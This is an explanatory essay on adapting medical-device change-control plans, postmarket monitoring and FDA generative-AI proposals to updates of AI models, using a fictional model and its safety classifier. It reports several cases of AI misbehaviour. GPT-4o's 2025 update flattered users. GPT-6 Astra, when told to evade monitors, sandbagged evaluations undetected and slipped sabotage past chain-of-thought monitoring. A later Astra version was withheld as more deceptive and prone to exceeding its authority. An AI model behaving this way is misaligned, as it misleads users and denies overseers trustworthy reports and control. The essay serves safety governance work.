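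According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an FDA discussion paper introduced the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in April 2019 as a possible way round the problem, and a 2022 law authorised manufacturers to include such plans in their submissions. A PCCP lists future changes, with their tests and pass marks, that the regulator authorises together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

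### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025), has the same three-part structure as the earlier edition (FDA, December 2024). One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

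The description of modifications states what will change. For this software, the false alarm rate will fall while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays about the same or improves. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test its performance and install the update. The manufacturer must keep the test data away from the people developing the software and set the pass marks in advance. In the example, false alarms have to fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original detected 90% of emergencies and the margin were two percentage points, the manufacturer would have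 to show that the new version detected at least 88%. If an update fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. For example, making an alarm less sensitive might reduce false alarms and so help nurses respond faster to real ones, but the alarm could also miss an emergency.

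The FDA then imagines that retraining gives the software an unplanned ability to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer can't add this claim under the plan and needs a new submission.

The December 2024 text recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, likewise describes the changes as specific, limited and verifiable. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

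Automatic updates, in which the software changes itself, are also eligible. The 2024 text describes them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far they can go. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the August guidance gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

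If a manufacturer makes a listed change by a different method from the one in its plan, or the change misses the plan's pass mark, it will probably need a new submission before releasing the update. Brown and Szewczyk warn that departing from the plan can make the device "adulterated or misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell. The FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, so a manufacturer can't rewrite its pass marks after a bad result.

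### How manufacturers use the plans

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the new version could not be meaningfully worse than the old one for any tested subgroup. Fibresolve is still a locked device, because its model changes only when the manufacturer releases an update.

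Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of those plans publicly covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues think manufacturers may be missing an opportunity, but have not identified why so few use these plans.

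The number of radiology devices with predetermined change control plans is rising. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025 alone. Outsiders can often learn from the public summaries what a manufacturer may change, but the summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no thresholds at which a decline would trigger retraining.

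Europe is moving in the same direction. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", except for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. The Commission's proposed reform would also add PCCPs to device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that PCCPs would help only with changes a manufacturer can foresee at the time of application, and that manufacturers of innovative AI often can't foresee them.

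ISO's 2026 specification on machine learning divides changes made after release into concept improvement, retraining and continuous learning. According to NSF, each affects risk management differently. Concept improvement presumably covers changes to the model's underlying design. Retraining usually means that the manufacturer fits the model to new data, checks it and releases it. With continuous learning, the software adapts during use, so a patient may encounter a version that nobody has tested. Under the specification, the risk management plan should define what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version, and how to track versions of the model and its data.

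Wren's weekly classifier updates would count as retraining. Most public chat models are also retrained in batches, so developers can test each version before release, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare harm could have affected many of them.

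OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company had checked before the launch:

- It ran fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality.
- Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, covered mainly malicious users and also high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- A small number of users tried the new version.

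The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The company trusted the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

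By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the written instructions included in every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, partly because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults. By then, some people had used the new model for up to five days.

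OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reward signal is a score that makes some replies more likely during training. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

In ISO 14971 terms, the main reward signal acted as a risk control. If a risk management file had listed it as one, an engineer who weakened it could have traced it to sycophancy and asked for a test. Someone would have had to enter sycophancy as a hazard first, which seems realistic because staff already knew about it.

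A PCCP might not have stopped the launch. The FDA would rightly have asked about the combined effect of the changes, but OpenAI did test the combined model. It had no pass mark for sycophancy. Under a plan based only on its existing tests, the update would have met every pass mark and OpenAI could still have released it. Setting pass marks in advance makes it harder to argue away a bad result, but pass marks don't account for a tester's unexpected doubt. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such doubts even when the numbers look good, and Wren's company would need a similar rule.

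### A safeguard that weakened in 2026

GPT-6 Astra shows that a new model can strengthen one safeguard and weaken another. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that the model had become harder to monitor.

One of OpenAI's safeguards monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. Astra can control this text better than Sol could and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation undetected and sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

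OpenAI released Astra anyway, with more monitoring than before, partly because other tests showed that it behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This evidence is less convincing where it comes from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, since a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags. Still, OpenAI compared how the safeguard performed on the two models and published an unflattering result, whereas tests of refusals alone would have shown only improvement.

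### What device rules assume about change

Control of changes to a device works because of five assumptions that are easy to overlook:

| Assumption | Why it usually holds for a device |
|---|---|
| The tested version is the version in use | The manufacturer locks the software between updates and identifies each new version |
| The manufacturer can list changes in advance | The device has a narrow intended use |
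| Each change has a fixed test | Doctors can establish the right answer, such as whether a patient became unstable |
| Whoever makes the change runs the test | Normally only the manufacturer can alter the software |
| Use and attackers stay the same between changes | Patients and hospital routines change slowly, and few people want to defeat an alarm |

Wren's company can make sure it tests the version in use, because it runs Wren on its own computers. Its record of each version should include the model, the written instructions, the classifier, the classifier's blocking threshold and any tools Wren can use. OpenAI improved GPT-4o's behaviour by changing only its written instructions, so a careless edit to a model's instructions could presumably make its behaviour worse. During a gradual release, two versions are in use at once, and each needs evidence.

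The company can list changes to the classifier in advance, but not changes to Wren. It knows that it will retrain the classifier on newly discovered disguises, even if it can't predict what they will be. It doesn't know what the next Wren will be able to do. The maker of the intensive care software could leave the software's unexpected ability out of the labelling until the FDA had reviewed it, but Wren's users would discover a new ability whether or not the company advertised it.

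Developers also combine many adjustments in one update. Ten adjustments can form 1,023 combinations, far too many to test. Developers can test the combination they intend to release, but they can't tell from a bad result which adjustments caused it.

Fixed tests become less reliable with repeated use. If the team corrects the classifier after every miss on the same 750 requests, the classifier may eventually do well on those requests without improving on others. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. Fixed tests also become outdated as attackers change their methods, so the company needs new requests as well as old ones.

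It also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. Suppose the company let each weekly version of the classifier miss up to 0.1 percentage points more attempts than the last. A classifier that started with a miss rate of 2% could reach 7.2% after 52 updates while passing every weekly check. The FDA's 2024 text avoids this by having manufacturers compare each new version with both the original and the latest one.

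This assumption holds for Wren because the same company changes and tests it. It fails for apps built on another company's model, which that company may change without the app maker's knowledge, and for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Even for Wren, the people running the tests work for a company that wants to release the update.

OpenAI did hold back one update in this position. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September 2026 that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its authority while pursuing a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A device maker cannot release an update that misses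 its pass mark unless it goes back to the FDA.

The weakest assumption for a public model is that use and attackers stay the same. OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous even before the update. Wren's risk could likewise rise overnight if someone published a bypass, even if the company had changed nothing. A PCCP covers only changes to the product, so the company would need a separate rule for outside changes like these.

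### The cost of retesting

The company can claim a miss rate below 0.4% after 750 tests without a miss. If it updates the classifier every week and tests each version afresh, it needs 52 × 750 = 39,000 tests a year to maintain that claim. If it made the claim separately for five dangerous tasks in each of ten languages, it would need 1.95 million tests a year.

The tests take little work to run but may take a lot to write. If a specialist took ten minutes to write each realistic request, 39,000 would take 6,500 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for three or four people. Adaptive testing would require more work on top of that.

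Repeating the test also gives the company more chances to pass a classifier that should fail. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 0.4% has about a 5% chance of passing. If all 52 versions in a year had that miss rate, two or three would probably pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one such mistake in a year below 5%, the company would need to run about 1,730 tests on each update without a miss, or roughly 90,000 tests a year.

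Automation can greatly reduce this burden. OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods (regression testing) and used automated attackers to look for new ones. Wren's company could do the same every night. But automated tests cover only what somebody thought to automate, and GPT-4o did well on its fixed tests while it was flattering people. Automation also doesn't make 75 variations of one attack any more independent of each other.

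The company can avoid more retesting by giving each safeguard its own version number and changing only one at a time. If only the classifier has changed, the trial in which the filtered Wren barely helped novices is still valid. But safeguards depend on the model they protect. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's reasoning became less reliable because the model had changed. Similarly, if a new version of Wren phrased its answers differently, classifier 7 might miss more of them even though the classifier hadn't changed. A change to the classifier may therefore require only the classifier's tests, but a change to Wren requires testing everything.

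Expiry dates help deal with changes outside the company. Entry BIO-1 lapses on 3 May even if Wren stays the same, so someone has to check whether attackers have improved. The date is a guess, however. If a bypass appeared the day after the chief risk officer signed the entry, a company that relied on the date alone could keep using outdated evidence for six months.

### When OpenAI reassesses a model

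OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both dates and events to prompt reviews. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI updates its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

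Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

The event-based rule is sensible and close to what device makers do. The exception for unchanged capabilities is harder to defend, because a model with the same capabilities becomes more dangerous if attackers learn to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI could still act under the event-based rule, but only if someone noticed the problem, and a regular check can find problems nobody has noticed. The exception for an imminent release is reasonable only if the new model soon replaces the old one, since people may otherwise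 keep using both.

The GPT-4o update might not have triggered a new report under these rules, because it changed the model's manner more than its capabilities and the framework covers only catastrophic risks. That limit is reasonable, but OpenAI needs another process to catch future problems like the update's flattery.

### A change plan for Wren's classifier

A PCCP suits Wren's classifier better than it suits Wren, because the classifier has one narrow job. A short plan might look like this, with every detail invented:

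| Part | Plan for classifier 7 |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | (a) Retraining on newly found disguises, at most once a week. (b) Small adjustments to the blocking threshold, within a stated range, to reduce wrongful refusals |
| Changes not covered | A new version of Wren, web search, another dangerous task, or a different design of classifier |
| Test data | Specialists write 1,600 new harmful requests for each update, and the people who train the classifier do not see them before the test |
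| Pass marks | The classifier blocks every attack in the company's archive and misses no more than two of the 1,600 new requests. Two experienced testers attack it for a day each and find no new bypass. It wrongly refuses no more than 50 of 100,000 ordinary requests and no more than five of 500 from biologists. It performs no worse than classifier 7 or the latest version in any major language |
| Release | The new version covers 5% of users for a day, then everyone. Staff can restore the previous version within an hour |
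| Emergency | If someone publishes a working bypass, staff may block it immediately but must complete all the tests within seven days |
| Impact assessment | Retraining may cause more wrongful refusals, and a looser threshold may let more disguises through. The company therefore never makes both changes in one update |
| Right to object | Any tester can stop a release by giving a written reason, even if the update meets every pass mark |
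| Expiry | 3 May, together with entry BIO-1 |

The company would have to amend BIO-1 so that it doesn't expire when a classifier update follows the plan. This is fairly safe because the entry assumes that the classifier misses 2% of attempts and that 10% of attackers have a shared bypass, so the weekly tests only have to show that the classifier is no worse than that.

The plan allows two misses in 1,600 tests because allowing none in 750 would reject too many good updates. Both results support the claim that the miss rate is below 0.4%. But a classifier that missed only 0.1% of requests would fail the zero-miss requirement more than half the time, while it would pass about 78% of the time if two misses in 1,600 were allowed. This means the company must run 83,200 tests a year instead of 39,000. It must also choose the number of tests in advance, because if it added tests after each miss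 until the result looked good, it would approve more bad classifiers.

Restoring the previous version is less safe for a classifier than it was for GPT-4o. OpenAI could return to a model whose behaviour it preferred, but Wren's old classifier may be vulnerable to the disguise that prompted the update. Staff might do better to keep the new version and correct its wrongful refusals, unless those refusals were putting patients at risk.

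The emergency rule is also a compromise. The FDA expects manufacturers to test a planned change before releasing it, but Wren's company may have only hours before a published bypass spreads. Blocking too much for a week will annoy some biologists, and a hurried fix might weaken the classifier elsewhere, but leaving a known bypass open would usually be worse.

This plan would not have a regulator's authorisation behind it, so it lacks what deters manufacturers from departing from a PCCP. The company could quietly raise the limit from two misses to three after a week of poor results. It could make that harder by publishing the pass marks and giving an outside reviewer every result, including the failures. If the plan were part of the framework that California requires large developers to publish and follow, breaking it could also lead to a penalty.

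## Evidence before and after release: what device regulators have learned

Under the change plan for the classifier in Wren, the fictional chat model, the company learns how each new version performs in tests. It will learn how the version performs against people the testers did not imagine only once the version is in use. The company could release early and watch closely, or test for longer and release with more confidence. Device regulators have argued about this balance for years, and in August 2026 the FDA asked whether generative AI should change it.

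ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect evidence both before and after release, and to add what they learn after release to the risk management file. Suppose the manufacturer of an infusion pump assumed that the clamp would stick once in 100,000 infusions, but hospitals' reports suggest it sticks once in 20,000. The manufacturer compares the new figure with its acceptance criteria and checks whether the overall residual risk is still acceptable. If the risk fails either test, the manufacturer goes back to choosing controls.

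Someone should also find out why the bench test missed the fault, because the same test may have missed it in other products.

### Assessing the company instead of the product

Between 2017 and 2022 the FDA tried to replace much of its review of individual software products with an evaluation of the companies that made them. The Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, recruited nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The FDA would assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. A company that did well could release lower-risk software after a shorter review, or none, and would collect data on how it performed in use.

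The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot assessed companies as well as their products, which suits software that changes often because a company's habits change more slowly than its code. But the FDA concluded in its September 2022 closing report that the approach would need new legislation, since existing law still required the agency to review individual products. The pilot also had to use the De Novo route, which few of the participants' products took. It therefore ended without showing whether software from well-run companies injures fewer people.

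Outsiders who rely on an AI developer's safety framework trust the developer's process in much the same way. Anthropic has one of the more detailed policies in the industry, yet it ran contractors' conversations without its biological filters for eleven months. A good process makes such a gap less likely, but finding one requires data from the product.

### What recalls and injury reports reveal

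Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements, followed by software that was slow or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. The FDA's 510(k) route often does not require a trial on patients.

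The study, published in *JAMA Health Forum*, supports asking for more evidence before release, but less firmly than it may seem. Manufacturers that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. The share of early recalls partly reflects timing, because devices authorised in 2024 had not been out long enough to be recalled late. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, so a faulty device that is badly monitored may never be recalled.

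Injury reports have the same weakness. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's public database of adverse events for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports, nearly all about fewer than five devices. The database doesn't show whether the other 800 or so are very safe or have errors that nobody reports.

Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system suits devices that break but works poorly for software that becomes less accurate because the patients or the disease have changed, or that gives very different results for similar patients. Suppose a program that reads scans starts to miss one more tumour in 50 after a hospital replaces its scanner. No single missed tumour looks like a malfunction, since doctors miss tumours too. To detect the problem, someone has to compare the miss rates before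 and after the change, and a report form about one patient does not collect those rates.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has explored such problems with manufacturers since 2024 in a testing programme called AI Airlock. Its pilot included a service from Newton's Tree that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals for declining performance, and software from Philips that uses generative AI to draft the conclusions of radiology reports. The Philips software is harder to monitor because a draft can mislead by omission, and reviewers have to agree on what counts as an error before they can count errors. Testing a few products can help a regulator choose what to measure, but it can't establish failure rates for a whole class of devices.

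### The FDA's risk grid for generative AI

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper, not guidance. It sets no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to do what it describes. It starts from the premise that software testers have traditionally tried a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the agency says, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

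The paper proposes a grid for deciding how much evidence a device needs. One axis ranks functions by what they do. The lowest level gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. The second gives information that directs action, such as strongly worded advice to go to hospital. The third acts under a clinician's supervision, and the highest acts alone. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output.

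Both axes of the grid affect the risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy for device makers, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice on a cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only provides information. A program that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

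According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA would judge a function by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end up telling the patient what to do, so testers would have to follow whole conversations. A device may move up the grid if its users cannot check its answers, as when a patient uses it instead of a specialist. Sending too many people to hospital counts as a risk, as does sending too few.

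*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, treating independence as a guide to the probability of harm and consequences as its severity. The comparison is useful but rough, because less supervision makes an error more likely to reach the patient without making errors more frequent. A very accurate program acting alone might injure fewer people than a poor one whose supervisor approves everything. The grid can therefore help decide how much evidence to ask for, but the manufacturer would still have to estimate the risk.

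The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but complains that the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It worries that a small difference in wording could lead to much heavier requirements, which would push companies to design around the boundary instead of the risk. It also objects to treating every patient-facing function as more dangerous, since information to discuss at a later appointment is different from advice to change a dose tonight. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has not said what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to existing device classes.

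The second axis does not work at all for Wren's biological hazard, because the harm comes from a correct answer. The company would have to replace it with the consequences if someone succeeds at the dangerous task.

### Benchmarks as a licensing exam

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to reviewing devices before sale, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams that sample a large subject and then work under supervision. A device would similarly be tested on benchmarks, which are reusable tests outside the clinic, before clinical confirmation. The paper lists ten benchmark elements, and manufacturers would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk.

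| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether the device seeks help soon enough, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Whether it resists jailbreaks, manipulation and gradual drift, and still answers legitimate questions |
| Safety | Calibration | Whether it admits uncertainty and leaves the matter to a clinician when it should |
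| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Whether it follows current guidelines and knows which drugs are unsafe for which patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks the right follow-up questions and avoids settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Whether it gets doses and units right and notices implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether people understand it, and whether it avoids pressure and misplaced trust |
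| Generalizability | Robustness | Whether repeated or reworded questions get consistent answers |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Whether it works across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Acting in several steps | Whether it notices when a tool fails and asks a person before doing anything irreversible |

The element on scope is the closest to what Wren's classifier does. Successful jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals both count as failures of this element, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to reduce one by quietly allowing more of the other.

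Manufacturers would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and the judges would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA would expect the same of a language model used as a judge. Innolitics welcomes this because people could grade 1,000 reports and an AI judge could learn from those grades how to grade the other 9,000. But a judge from another company can still miss the same errors as the device. For example, if both models learned from the same outdated textbook, the judge may approve the device's outdated answer, so people should also grade a sample of the answers the judge has passed.

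A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, the best models may all score close to 100%, and the questions may not reflect real patients. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep test data secret and run parts of the assessment. This arrangement would also help with Wren, because its test requests would be less useful if they were published.

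The comparison with doctors has a serious limit. An exam covers a small part of medicine, but examiners know from long experience that someone who passes can probably do many things it did not cover. A model's abilities are not related in the same way, so it may explain a rare disease correctly and then confuse milligrams with micrograms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reasonably prefers testing a device on the particular tasks it has to perform and stating where it is unreliable, rather than making a broad finding of "competency".

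Lenz makes the more basic criticism that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She argues that pass marks should come from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA does not explain how to write those requirements for a device whose answers vary. Wren's company had the same difficulty with a requirement that said only "prevent".

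### Five ways to confirm performance in the clinic

A good benchmark score may not survive contact with hurried staff and real patients. The FDA lists five kinds of clinical confirmation, which become more rigorous and generally expose patients to more risk:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on records of past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device works alongside staff on live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its output.
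3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases.
5. The manufacturer runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the fifth. The FDA has not settled how large the studies should be or what they should compare the device with. WSGR lists possible comparators, including an accepted correct answer, a panel of clinicians, and the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice. For some devices, it may make more sense to test the doctor and the software as a team. For others, the fair comparison may be with the care a patient would otherwise get, which could be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

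Shadow deployment would be useful for Wren. The company could run classifier 8 beside classifier 7 for a week, record what each would have blocked, and have specialists judge the cases where they differ. It would get a good measure of wrongful refusals but learn much less about attackers, who will start looking for classifier 8's weaknesses only when it begins to block them.

The FDA would test the device that people will use, not just the general-purpose foundation model it is built on. Instructions, data sources, filters and screen design all affect the result. A foundation model that scores 95% on a medical exam could be dangerous in a product that gives it the wrong patient's notes.

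Accounts differ on whether the FDA has already cleared a device that uses a large language model. MedTech Dive reported, after the discussion paper came out, that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics identifies a 510(k) clearance for UpDoc (K253281, dated 23 December 2025), which it describes as software that converses through a language model but internally follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics offers better evidence because it gives a specific clearance number and date, but the accounts may both be true, since a company can obtain clearance before it starts selling a device. The clearance Innolitics describes covers a narrow function and would be a poor precedent for a model that chooses treatments by itself.

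### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The FDA's paper asks whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker does more monitoring after release. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after certain changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Statistical checks could show whether performance declines as patients, data or the model change. AI supervisors might do some of this work, although someone would have to evaluate them too.

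Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything, while monitoring can catch failures that no study would have predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this argument because it helps companies obtain clearance, but its point about unpredictable failures is sound. For example, the GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests and then flattered people on a scale that the company's small trial had not revealed.

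Another part of the argument is that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway. If so, the FDA could have the monitoring without accepting less evidence before release. The better case for an exchange is that the agency would gain things that voluntary monitoring does not automatically provide, such as regular access to the results and agreed thresholds for withdrawing the device.

How much risk patients bear in the meantime depends on how often someone reports an injury. If each injury has a probability *d* of producing a report, independently of the others, and the manufacturer acts after *k* reports, the expected number of injuries by then is:

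k / d

Suppose a device sometimes recommends too much insulin, and the manufacturer acts after three reports. By then, about six patients will have been injured if clinicians report half of the injuries, and about 60 if they report one in 20. Six brief episodes of low blood sugar might be acceptable if patients get a useful device a year earlier, but 60 deaths would not be. Early release is therefore most defensible when injuries are mild, visible and easy to connect with the device, and when the manufacturer can stop its use quickly.

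Experience gives some reason to doubt that the FDA will go through with it. According to Lenz, earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions, but in practice the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. She also thinks that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the suggestions for review before sale appear to fit existing processes. A regulator that relaxes its review before sale without yet being able to enforce monitoring afterward accepts more risk.

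It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reported in October, in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, that healthcare providers want developers held accountable for safety and performance, arguing that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is largely true of the software, but to judge whether an answer did any harm, the manufacturer needs the hospital's information about which patients it treats and what happened to them. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, has opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices and prefers to build on existing quality rules, according to MedTech Dive. The hundreds of AI devices with hardly any injury reports suggest that the existing rules do not produce enough information, although a single monitoring schedule for every device would be wasteful.

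### When the supplier changes the model

If a device maker builds on another company's model, that model may change suddenly, even when the device maker has tested its own software thoroughly and altered nothing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering a range of responses to changes in a device, from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to authorisation before the change. A predetermined change control plan might cover some updates, but a manufacturer can hardly list in advance changes its supplier has not yet decided to make.

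The simplest protection is a contract that lets the manufacturer stay on a named version and requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. The manufacturer can also run its own tests every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. This would catch a large change quickly, but a rare failure is harder to detect. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous answers from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the manufacturer asks 500 new, representative questions a night, it has only a 39% chance of seeing a dangerous answer on the first night. Over a week the chance rises to 97%, but even the old version would have produced at least one in about 30% of weeks. The manufacturer should therefore test further after a single dangerous answer before blaming the supplier.

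If a small firm used Wren in an app for nurses, Wren's company would be the supplier. Classifier 8 might meet every pass mark in its change plan but block a few more questions about poisoning. Wren's company would record this in its own file as a slight increase in wrongful refusals, but it may belong in the app's file as a new hazardous situation, because a nurse with a poisoned patient would get no answer. Wren's company cannot foresee every such use, so it should at least tell its customers what has changed and let them test the new version first.

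The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model could give the agency confidential information. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, safeguards, and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file without seeing its confidential contents. The FDA would not be approving the model, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

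A file of this kind could ease the problem of publishing evidence about AI safeguards. Wren's company can't publish working attacks, but it could give them to a regulator, who could check whether the public summary was fair. But filing would be voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and the developer with the worst results would have the least reason to file. Customers could create an incentive by refusing to build medical products on a model without a file.

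By late October, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing recommendations, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and draft advice on generative AI. A draft would still be some way from a settled rule. Covington notes that the key guidance took years to arrive after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, and that the FDA set much of its policy in the meantime through decisions on individual products.

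### An FDA for AI models?

Some people want a regulator to approve the most advanced AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs and high-risk devices. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws lessons from the FDA for the oversight of foundation models. It recommends that developers have to prove safety, pass checks at several points, and remain under oversight after release. The FDA can demand information and refuse approval, so companies have a strong reason to produce evidence they might not otherwise collect.

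Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more cautious. They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They identify four places where it fits frontier AI badly:

- It is hard to define the product, since a model can change and people can combine it with other tools.
- Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, let alone their probabilities.
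- The risks can spread to people who never used the product.
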